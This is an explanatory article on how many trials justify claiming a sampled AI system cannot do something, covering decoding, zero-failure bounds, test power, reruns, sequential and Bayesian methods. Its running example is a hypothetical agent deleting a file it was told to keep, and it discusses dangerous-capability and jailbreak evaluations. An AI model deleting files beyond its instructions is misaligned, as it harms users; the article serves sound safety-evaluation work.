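# How many trials justify claiming that a stochastic AI system cannot perform an action

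## What does "cannot" mean for a system that samples its outputs?

A stochastic system's behaviour depends partly on chance, so the same starting conditions can lead to different results. Most AI systems built on language models are stochastic. Developers and regulators still often want to say without qualification that such a system cannot do something, such as help build a weapon or delete a customer's records. The evidence is usually a test in which the system ran some number of times and never took the action. How many runs would justify the claim depends on which meaning of "cannot" is intended, and ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish between them.

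### From scores to sampled text

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

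*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The program can divide every score by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures shift probability towards the top-scoring token, and high ones spread it more evenly. The last column of the table concerns a rule called top-p, explained below.

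| Temperature | a | b | c | Tokens that top-p keeps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 1 in 10 trillion | a |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | a, b |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | a, b |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | a, b, c |

At temperature 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Most providers set the default temperature to 1.0, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), so a system in ordinary use samples its outputs.

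Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but on commercial servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. The company asked one model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

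That was one prompt on one model, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports the same kind of variation in a hosted OpenAI model, whose outputs at temperature 0 differed roughly a quarter of the time. Rounding is probably a minor source of rare actions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding noticeably changes token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changes those near 0 or 1. Rounding can still change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied early in a run, and the run then continues from different text.

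### An agent and a file to keep

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. Suppose a user asks one to free up space in a folder but keep the file `ledger.csv`. A trial is one independent opportunity for the agent to do the wrong thing. In this example, a trial is one complete run on a fresh copy of the folder, with the same instruction, model version, temperature and tools, and a limit of 30 commands. The event is the removal of `ledger.csv` at any moment in the run, even if the agent later restores it. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether the event has occurred. Here, the judge can be a small program that logs every operation on the file. For an event such as "gives dangerous medical advice", the judge would have to be a person or another model, and would make mistakes. The event rate, p, is the probability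 that one trial produces the event.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same quantity for text as the probability that a model, given a certain prompt and output length, produces something that a judge marks as harmful. Once an output becomes harmful, the definition counts it as harmful whatever follows, much as an engineer counts a robot's run as unsafe once the robot has hit an obstacle. For the same reason, restoring the ledger afterwards does not cancel the event.

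Suppose that in one run out of 200 the agent writes a deletion command with a wildcard, a pattern that matches many files at once, and that one in ten of those commands matches the ledger. If the event can happen no other way, p is 1/200 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,000. A single clean run gives almost no information about p. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues, for harmful text, that a safe output shows only that the sampled path was safe, not how much probability lies on the other paths.

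The probability p also depends on the test conditions as much as on the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester must specify for a result to be meaningful, including the system version, temperature, tools, computing budget and evaluator. Rewording the user's request may change p from 1 in 50 to 1 in a million.

### Why zero and non-zero probabilities settle so little

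Softmax gives every token a positive probability, because e raised to any power is positive. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it, so it is also positive. An ordinary softmax therefore gives every text within the length limit some chance of appearing, except where the computer rounds a very small probability to zero. These texts include the command that deletes the ledger and a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof.

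It would be odd to conclude that the model is able to do all these things. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM would write any particular eight-token command with probability 1 in 10^40. They argue that although UNIFORM might emit anything, very few statements about what it is able to do are true.

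Many systems do not sample from the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that both rules set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) checked human-written texts against five open models and found that top-k with k = 10 would have ruled out about 18% of the tokens the writers chose. With k = 50, or with top-p at 0.9, the share was about 8%.

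Truncation can make a token impossible to sample, but Garcés Arias and colleagues stress that this impossibility belongs to the pair of model and decoding rule, so a new rule can make the token reachable again without any change to the model. In the table above, if the program applies the temperature first, top-p at 0.9 excludes token c at temperature 1 and readmits it at temperature 2. A zero probability for one token at one step also doesn't make an action impossible, because many possible runs can lead to the action and truncation would have to block all of them. For example, if truncation blocks the usual deletion command, the agent may still overwrite the ledger with another file or write a short script that removes it.

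### Four readings

On the strictest reading, "the agent cannot delete the ledger" means that the probability of the agent deleting it is exactly zero. This is true if, for example, the operating system denies the agent permission to alter the file and the agent has no way around that restriction. The claim then holds for the agent in that installation because of the file's permissions.

On a second reading, "cannot" means that the event rate is below a stated threshold under stated conditions. An example is "In this set-up, at temperature 1, fewer than one run in 10,000 removes the ledger." Even if this is true, the event could still happen on the next run.

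People who worry about dangerous knowledge or skill usually use "cannot" to mean that the system lacks the ability, so that no reasonable elicitation would produce the action. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget, training and effort that people use to get a system's best performance. In the ledger example, this claim is false even before any test, because the agent deletes other files in the same folder as part of its job and would presumably delete the ledger if the user asked.

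The developer of the file agent probably means that the agent is able to delete the ledger but tends not to. The accurate phrase for that is "does not". "Cannot" implies that the agent lacks the ability, when a new prompt or a confusing folder could still lead it to delete the ledger.

Some researchers define ability by success rates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a task. Success is a "statistical impossibility" below the lower threshold, which is near zero, and the task is reliably solvable above the upper one. The upper threshold is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses, which is sensible for measuring skill. The range between the thresholds still matters a great deal for measuring danger, because it includes a deletion rate of 1 in 2,000, and a file deleted by chance is still lost.

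### Lucky successes

Doing something once need not show an ability to do it, a problem Anthony Kenny raised in 1976 with the example of a dart player. In a version of the case from a reader's comment on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website, Sam is not very good at darts but usually hits the board. It seems true that Sam can hit the board, but it seems untrue that Sam can hit the top half, or that Sam can hit the bottom half, even though nearly every throw lands in one of them. An outcome may therefore occur about half the time without the player being able to bring it about. Sam lacks control over which half the dart hits, and the frequency of hits alone does not measure that control.

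*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) separates two senses of "can" with another dart player, a small child named Susie who hardly ever reaches the board. It is true that "it can happen that Susie hits the bullseye on this throw", but not clearly true that "Susie is able to hit the bullseye on this throw". On the paper's account, a person can do something when there is a practically available action that, if tried, would get it done. An action normally counts as available only if the person knows that it is a way of doing the thing. In another example, Lizzie gets one press on a panel of 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. She is able to press any of the buttons, but because she does not know which one wins, there is a natural sense in which she is not able to win.

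The same applies to software. Suppose a four-digit code protects the ledger and the agent gets one guess per run. It will guess the code about once in 10,000 runs, but that success, like Lizzie's lucky press, would not amount to an ability to break the lock. If the agent gets 10,000 guesses in one run, however, it can try every code and is certain to succeed. The larger budget gives the same model a new ability, which is one reason a claim of inability has to include the budget.

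*Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) supports the opposite intuition. A terrible player who has just hit the bullseye by a fluke can compellingly argue, "so I was able to", and anyone who saw the throw must concede it. Both intuitions can be right if "able" and "unable" are not the only options, and Mandelkern and colleagues hold that "Susie cannot hit the bullseye" is not clearly true either. One fluke is therefore too little evidence to establish that a system has an ability, but enough to undermine the claim that it cannot perform the action.

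Harding and Sharadin adapt this literature to machine learning. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as prompts and sampling settings, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the output is best explained as directed at the task, which can be tested. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the phrasing changes. A model told to reply with a random number between 50 and 60 will also sometimes answer 57, but it fails this test. They acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot always distinguish between two explanations of an output.

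Their definition makes inability hard to prove. A capability needs only one favourable set of conditions, so a claim of inability covers every set of conditions, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. They also note that for harmful acts, such as producing hate speech, people may care whether the model does it in any situation at all, so the degree of reliability that counts will vary with the act.

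### Capability and propensity

The ledger example shows the difference between what researchers now call capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it "tends" to do. The count from a test does not distinguish them. If 500 runs leave the ledger intact, the agent may be following the instruction, or a fault in the test may have stopped its deletion commands from working. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing propensity tests often confuse the two when tasks vary in difficulty.

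Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend several models to AI evaluators, including a simple one from educational testing. In that model, a student who has the skill still gets an item wrong with some "slip" probability, and a student who lacks it gets the item right with some "guess" probability. The code-guessing agent has a guess probability of 1 in 10,000. An agent that could write a working exploit but refuses 99.9% of the time has, in effect, a slip probability of 0.999, and 100 trials would most likely show no exploit. Jo and Wilson add that AI errors are partly systematic, because temperature, phrasing and context shift the results. Averaging over more runs at one setting does not remove this systematic error.

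Whether a system "cannot" perform an action also depends on what counts as part of the system. If a filter blocks every harmful output, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. Similarly, "the product cannot delete the ledger" is true only while the ledger is locked, but "the model cannot delete files" is false with or without the lock.

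### Which methods bear on which reading

Repeated sampling measures how often an event occurs, so it directly tests "cannot" when the word is read as a claim about rates. Testing the other readings requires additional evidence or assumptions. Some of the remaining methods estimate a rate, while others look for a counterexample.

| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
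| Counting trials without an event, which yields a zero-failure bound (the highest rate still compatible with seeing none) | A rate below a threshold; "does not", if other evidence shows the ability | Other conditions; whether the ability exists |
| Combining the count with prior belief | A probability that the rate is below a threshold | The same, plus disputes about the prior |
| Importance sampling and splitting, which make rare events common and then correct for it | Rates too small to count directly | Conditions outside the chosen distribution |
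| Adversarial search for inputs that produce the event | Inability, to the extent that the search was thorough | How often ordinary use would produce the event |
| Strong elicitation, checked on a system known to have the ability | Inability under that level of effort | Better elicitation later |
| Exclusion by design, such as a file permission | Probability zero, if the barrier holds | What the model would do without the barrier |

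Rate methods include work such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. Even a very small estimate does not show that an event has zero probability, and neither does any number of trials without the event. However, one trial in which the event occurs refutes a claim of zero probability under the test conditions.

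## How much does a test with no events show?

A test in which the event never occurs rules out high event rates but not low ones, and more trials rule out lower rates. For example, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest rate of such injuries still compatible with these results ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

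### Deriving the bound

Suppose the file agent removes the ledger with probability p in each run. The probability that it never removes the ledger in n independent runs is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 100 runs will pass without a removal 37% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. If p is 5%, this will happen only 0.6% of the time.

The zero-failure bound is the rate at which a clean test would be just surprising enough to count as evidence. By convention that means a probability of 5%, so the bound is the p that solves

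(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 clean runs this is 1 − 0.9705, or 2.95%. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound is about 4.6/n.

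Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule of three widely known in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis, and they repeat an example from the 1983 paper. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

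The formula is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 for any number of events. Their one-sided upper limit is the rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of showing no more events than it did. With no events, that condition becomes the equation above. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails here because the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero. The interval then has zero width, so a single trial without the event would seem to prove it impossible. Some regulators require exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), and Clopper and Pearson's is by far the most widely used of them.

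| Trials | 95% bound, no events | 3/n | 95% bound, one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.047% |

The last column comes from the same method. With one event, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, the solution of (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05, where the second term is the chance of exactly one event. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, also gets 4.7/n, but with a Bayesian method that puts 2.5% in each tail, so the match is partly luck. After the first event, the best single estimate of the rate rises from zero to 1/n, while the upper limit rises by little more than half. One deletion in 1,000 runs therefore refutes the claim that the agent never deletes the ledger, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that deletions are rare.

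### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% means that if a tester ran many independent tests of the same fixed size on a system, the upper bound would fall below the system's true event rate in at most 5% of them. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, warns against reading it as a probability that the true rate is low or as a prediction that later use will be free of errors.

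The first reading fails because how far to trust one test with no events depends on what kinds of system were likely to be tested, which is a matter of prior belief. If 1,000 systems all have a true event rate of exactly 1% and each gets a 299-trial test, about 50 of the tests will record no events. Each of those tests gives an upper bound of 0.997%, which is wrong because the true rate is higher. If all 1,000 systems instead had a rate of zero, every test would record no events and every bound would be right.

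The second misreading is easy to check with numbers. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, the next 1,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including at least one event. If the rate were ten times lower, the chance would still be about a quarter. Zero is the rate that best fits a clean test, so the bound isn't an estimate of the rate either. It is the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out.

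The bound also covers only the conditions of the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test sets no limit on the rate in deployment. Suppose the file agent mishandles only folders with Arabic file names, and the test contained none. The agent could complete ten thousand clean runs and still delete the ledger in every such folder. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge misses nothing. If the prompts are closely related or the judge is careless, the true bound is weaker than the calculated one.

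### From a target rate to a number of trials

A developer usually starts with the event rate p that the test must rule out and needs to find the number of trials, n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Claim to support | Clean trials needed at 95% | Clean trials needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
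| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the claimed maximum rate tenfold requires about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 removes the ledger would take 29,956 clean runs.

Public test suites are much smaller than that. Kaur examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, supports an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, if a model complies with none of them and each request counts as one trial. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would comply with none of them 59% of the time. Seven of the eight suites are still large enough to support a claim of "below 1%".

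Small tests can support a stronger claim when an agent must pass several steps to complete a task. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who divided a task into four milestones and started two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from a prepared state before each milestone. Both models failed every time. Ten failures at one milestone are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. But completing the task in one unbroken run requires four successes in a row, and the reanalysis implies that the chance of this is less than about 1 in 16,600, at 97.5% confidence.

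That figure depends on the assumptions that the agent has no other route to the goal and that, whatever happened earlier, it does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. The runs did not test these assumptions. Højmark and colleagues (2024) reported that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### The chance that a good system passes

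*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided statistical test. The tester chooses a safety threshold, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The test starts from the assumption that the true success rate is too high, and the tester concludes that it is below the threshold only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption.

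What a test with no events shows depends on whether the tester starts by assuming that the system is safe or unsafe. *Seeking evidence of absence* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) describes a common mistake among researchers who check the assumptions behind a statistical model. They take a failure to reject "no violation" as evidence that the assumption holds. A tester who started from "this system is safe" could make the same mistake with five trials, because so few trials would seldom produce an event. If the tester instead starts from "this system is unsafe" and requires evidence to reject that, too small a test can never pass a system. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing changes to AI agents, also requires evidence before an agent can pass. The lower confidence limit on the agent's success rate must reach the required level, which caps the chance of passing an agent that falls short.

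A test that rarely passes bad systems may also rarely pass good ones. A test's power is the probability that it passes a system whose rate is below the threshold. The table compares three tests of whether a system's rate is below 1%. Each passes a system with a rate of exactly 1% about 5% of the time.

| True event rate | 299 trials, no events allowed | 473 trials, up to 1 event | About 1,940 trials, up to 12 events |
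|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A system at half the permitted rate fails the 299-trial test almost four times in five. To have an 80% chance of passing any test that allows no events, a system needs a true rate of about one-thirteenth of the threshold. The trial counts in the earlier table (299, 2,995 and so on) are therefore the fewest that could support a claim. A developer who expects an occasional event should plan a larger test and decide in advance how many events to allow.

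A test with fewer than 299 trials has zero power to show that a rate is below 1%. After 100 trials with no events, the upper bound on the rate is still 2.95%, so even a system that never produces the event cannot pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The capabilities may well be absent, but the tests were too small to show it reliably.

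"Power" sometimes refers to the harder task of telling two models apart. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench would detect that fall 23% of the time. A suite can therefore be large enough to bound a new model's harm rate but too small to show that the new model is safer than the old one.

### Testing many capabilities

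A developer may test for twenty dangerous capabilities at once. If the system were at the 1% threshold on all of them, and each had its own 299-trial test, the chance of at least one test with no events would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A reader of the report could then easily believe that a capability had been ruled out when it had not.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two standard corrections for this setting. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the twenty tests is allowed a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. At a threshold of 1%, that raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. Each of the twenty claims needs only about twice as many trials as a single claim would, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Simes's correction ranks the results from strongest to weakest and compares the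 strongest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on. It can sometimes detect that at least one rate is below the threshold when Bonferroni's cannot.

Whether a correction is needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the developer claims separately that testing ruled out each capability, a correction is needed because each claim adds another chance of error. If the developer claims only that all twenty rates are below 1%, and only when all twenty tests are clean, 299 trials per capability are enough. If any capability had a rate of 1% or more, its test would produce at least one event, and so prevent the joint claim, at least 95% of the time.

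### Repeating a test until it comes out clean

Rerunning a single test causes the same problem, and a reader of the final report cannot see the reruns. Suppose the file agent's true event rate is 1% and its developer wants to report a rate below 1%. A 299-trial test will have no events 5% of the time. If the developer discards each failed test and starts again, the chance of getting at least one clean test is 10% after two tests, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. A developer who stops each test at its first event needs only about 1,900 trials in total, on average, to get 299 clean ones in a row.

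A team can produce a misleading record without intending to. Suppose an event occurs at trial 180, an engineer decides that the test folder was set up badly, and the team fixes the folder and starts over. The engineer may be right, but if the team looks for faults only after an event, it will discard trials with events more often than trials without them.

Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials, sees one event, and runs 174 more because one event in 473 trials also supports a bound of 1%. A system with a true event rate of 1% would pass either rule alone at most 5% of the time, but it would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time, and further extensions would add to that. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the general point, in their own setting, that a rule needs its own calculation of error if someone chooses it after seeing the responses or if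 it may pass a system after some successes.

Either a one-sided or a two-sided limit is valid if the tester chooses it before seeing the data. With no events in n trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.996/n if one-sided and 3.689/n if two-sided, because a two-sided interval puts 2.5% in each tail. In 2004, the online calculator at StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* began switching to the lower, one-sided limit whenever the count was zero. It dropped the switch in 2007, after an exchange with the economist Karl Schlag, because intervals that switch after seeing the data can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. For example, if the true rate is 0.33% and a test has 1,000 trials, they miss it about 5.7% of the time.

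Preregistration is the simplest fix. Before testing, the developer publishes the event, the judge, the number of trials, the pass rule and the faults that void a trial, and afterwards reports every test it started. Kaur recommends setting the harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance. Preregistration lets readers count reruns, though it doesn't forbid them. Ten tests of 299 trials at a true rate of 1% would contain about 30 events, so a reader who saw all ten results would not rely on a single test with no events.

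Developers also have good reason to test again when they have changed the system. Old failures are then weaker evidence about the new version, but if ten successive fixes achieve nothing, the chance that at least one of the ten tests is clean is still 40%. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), a paper on automatic controllers, handles repeated certification by giving each new test a smaller share of one error budget, and the shares never total more than that budget. With a total budget of 5% and a threshold of 1%, its formula would require about 370 clean trials in the first test, 500 in the second and 785 in the tenth. However many times the developer tests, the chance of ever passing a version at or above the threshold is at most 5%.

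### Tests that can stop at any time

With sequential methods, the tester doesn't need to fix the number of trials in advance. These methods work like a bet against the claim that the system is too dangerous. The tester starts with a score of 1. In a test of whether the event rate is below 1%, designed for systems with a rate of about 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each event halves it. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.995/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, so the score stays level on average. If the true rate is higher, the score falls on average. In either case, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check the score after every trial and pass the system as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of passing a system whose true rate is 1% or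 higher.

A system with no events passes this test after 595 trials. One early event delays the pass to trial 734, and a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes after about 690 trials on average. The zero-failure test is the riskiest version of the same bet, because a single event reduces the score to zero. Each trial without an event multiplies the score by 1/0.99, so the score reaches 20 after 299 such trials in a row.

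Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the classic sequential method, the sequential probability ratio test, which also has a lower limit at which the tester stops and fails the system. They report that when the system lacks the capability, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average, with no loss of reliability. For a 1% threshold, no sequential method can pass a system after fewer than 299 clean trials, because a rule that required only 298 would pass a system that performs the action in exactly 1% of trials slightly more than 5% of the time. The saving must therefore be relative to larger fixed tests that tolerate a few events, since a sequential test can stop earlier than those when no events appear.

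Savings can be larger in ordinary benchmarking. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports an 80% cut in computing cost on a leaderboard of vision-language models, while allowing a confidence interval 2.5 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is fine for ranking models but can't show that a rate is below 0.1%.

Statisticians disagree about whether a tester's reason for stopping should affect the conclusion. In a Bayesian analysis, a complete record of trials supports the same conclusion whatever that reason was. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), a write-up of a conference talk, argues that people who audit AI are closer to "error statisticians", who judge a result by how often its method would mislead. It suggests that preregistration and adjustment for selection might therefore matter in AI too. This dispute is about complete records,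 and neither view justifies leaving out failed tests.

Betting methods also let an auditor change the plan during an audit. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor uses earlier results to choose which groups of cases to examine next, and keeps two scores, one to detect a group on which the system fails and the other to certify the system.

Once the developer has catalogued some failures, the more useful quantity may be the chance that the next output fails in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance, valid no matter when the developer stops testing. The bound builds on the older Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to calculate the probability of unseen kinds. If most kinds of failure on record have occurred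 only once, there are probably other kinds that haven't appeared yet.

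## How does prior belief change what a null result shows?

A null result is a test in which the event never occurred. To calculate the probability that a system's rate is low, a tester also needs a prior, meaning beliefs held before the test about which rates are likely. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would produce the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The updated beliefs are called the posterior.

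### Updating a beta prior

If the file agent's event rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often describe a prior for p with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Its shape depends on a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^n adds n to the second exponent, so n clean runs turn a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having seen a events in a + b earlier trials.

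The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its 95% upper bound after n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/n, which is almost the same as the zero-failure bound. Someone who accepts this prior can say that p is below the bound with 95% probability. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), has a density that rises without limit near 0 and 1, and its upper bound is about 1.9/n. The table adds a third prior, for a tester who expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

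| Prior | Posterior after 299 clean trials | 95% upper bound | Chance of an event in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 300) | 0.99% | 0.33% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 299.5) | 0.64% | 0.17% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Beta(1, 1298) | 0.23% | 0.08% |

The last column is the posterior mean. For the uniform prior, it follows from Laplace's rule of succession (1774). Under that rule, after n clean trials, the chance that the next one is also clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 299 clean trials, that chance is 300/301.

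*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies beta updating to language models, with a separate distribution for each prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the paper found a 90% probability that there is at least one request to which the tested model gives a harmful answer more than 98% of the time.

### Why a continuous prior cannot support "impossible"

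Laplace's rule extends to more than one future trial. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 clean trials, the file agent has a 50% chance of completing the next 300 without deleting the ledger and a 2.9% chance of completing the next 10,000 without doing so. As m grows, the chance falls towards zero. A tester who starts from the uniform prior is therefore certain from the outset that the agent would eventually delete the ledger.

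The same is true of every continuous prior. Under such a prior, probability is area under a curve, and the single point p = 0 has no area. Clean trials change the curve's height, but a point still has no area. The tester can become more and more confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, or below 1 in a million, without giving any probability to p = 0. An observed rate of zero does not establish that p = 0 either. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.5%, at which 1,000 trials still come out clean about 0.67% of the time. The paper's stopping rule supports only the claim that p is below a stated tolerance.

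This consequence troubled people long before anyone tested AI. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote Augustus De Morgan's example from 1847. If 100 instances of a law have all conformed and 1,000 remain, Laplace's reasoning gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest conforming. De Morgan accepted the calculation but noted that people usually know more than the count. For example, they know that nature tends to follow uniform laws. Between 1919 and 1923, Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed solving the problem by giving the law itself some prior probability. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the formula for this approach in 1932.

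### Giving impossibility some prior weight

Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, reproduce Haldane's result. Suppose a tester gives p = 0 a prior probability of k and spreads the remaining 1 − k over an alternative, meaning one or more positive rates. After n clean trials, the probability that p = 0 is

k / (k + (1 − k) × A),

where A is the average chance of n clean trials under the alternative. If p = 0, a clean test is certain, which is why the first term is just k.

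Suppose that, before testing, we give a 50% probability that the system cannot perform the action. If it can, and we treat all nonzero rates as equally likely, the probability that the action never occurs in n trials is 1/(n + 1). After 299 trials without the action, the probability that the system cannot perform it is therefore 300/301, or 99.7%. Now suppose the only alternative is that the system performs the action at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Such a system would complete 299 trials without performing the action 97.1% of the time, so the same result raises the probability of impossibility to only 50.7%.

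| Alternative to p = 0 | Chance of 299 clean trials under it | Probability that p = 0 afterwards | Clean trials needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 0 to 1, uniformly | 0.33% | 99.7% | 18 |
| 1% | 4.95% | 95.3% | 293 |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 57.4% | 2,943 |
| 0.01% | 97.1% | 50.7% | 29,443 |
| Each tenfold range from 1 in a million up to 1 equally likely | 54.6% | 64.7% | about 386,000 |

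All five testers begin undecided about whether the event is possible, and all see the same data. They reach different conclusions because they considered different alternatives to impossibility. The uniform alternative puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1%, and 299 clean trials are strong evidence against those rates. The probability of impossibility therefore rises, even though the trials barely distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 10,000. A reported 99.7% probability of impossibility mostly reflects how little prior probability the tester gave to very low nonzero rates.

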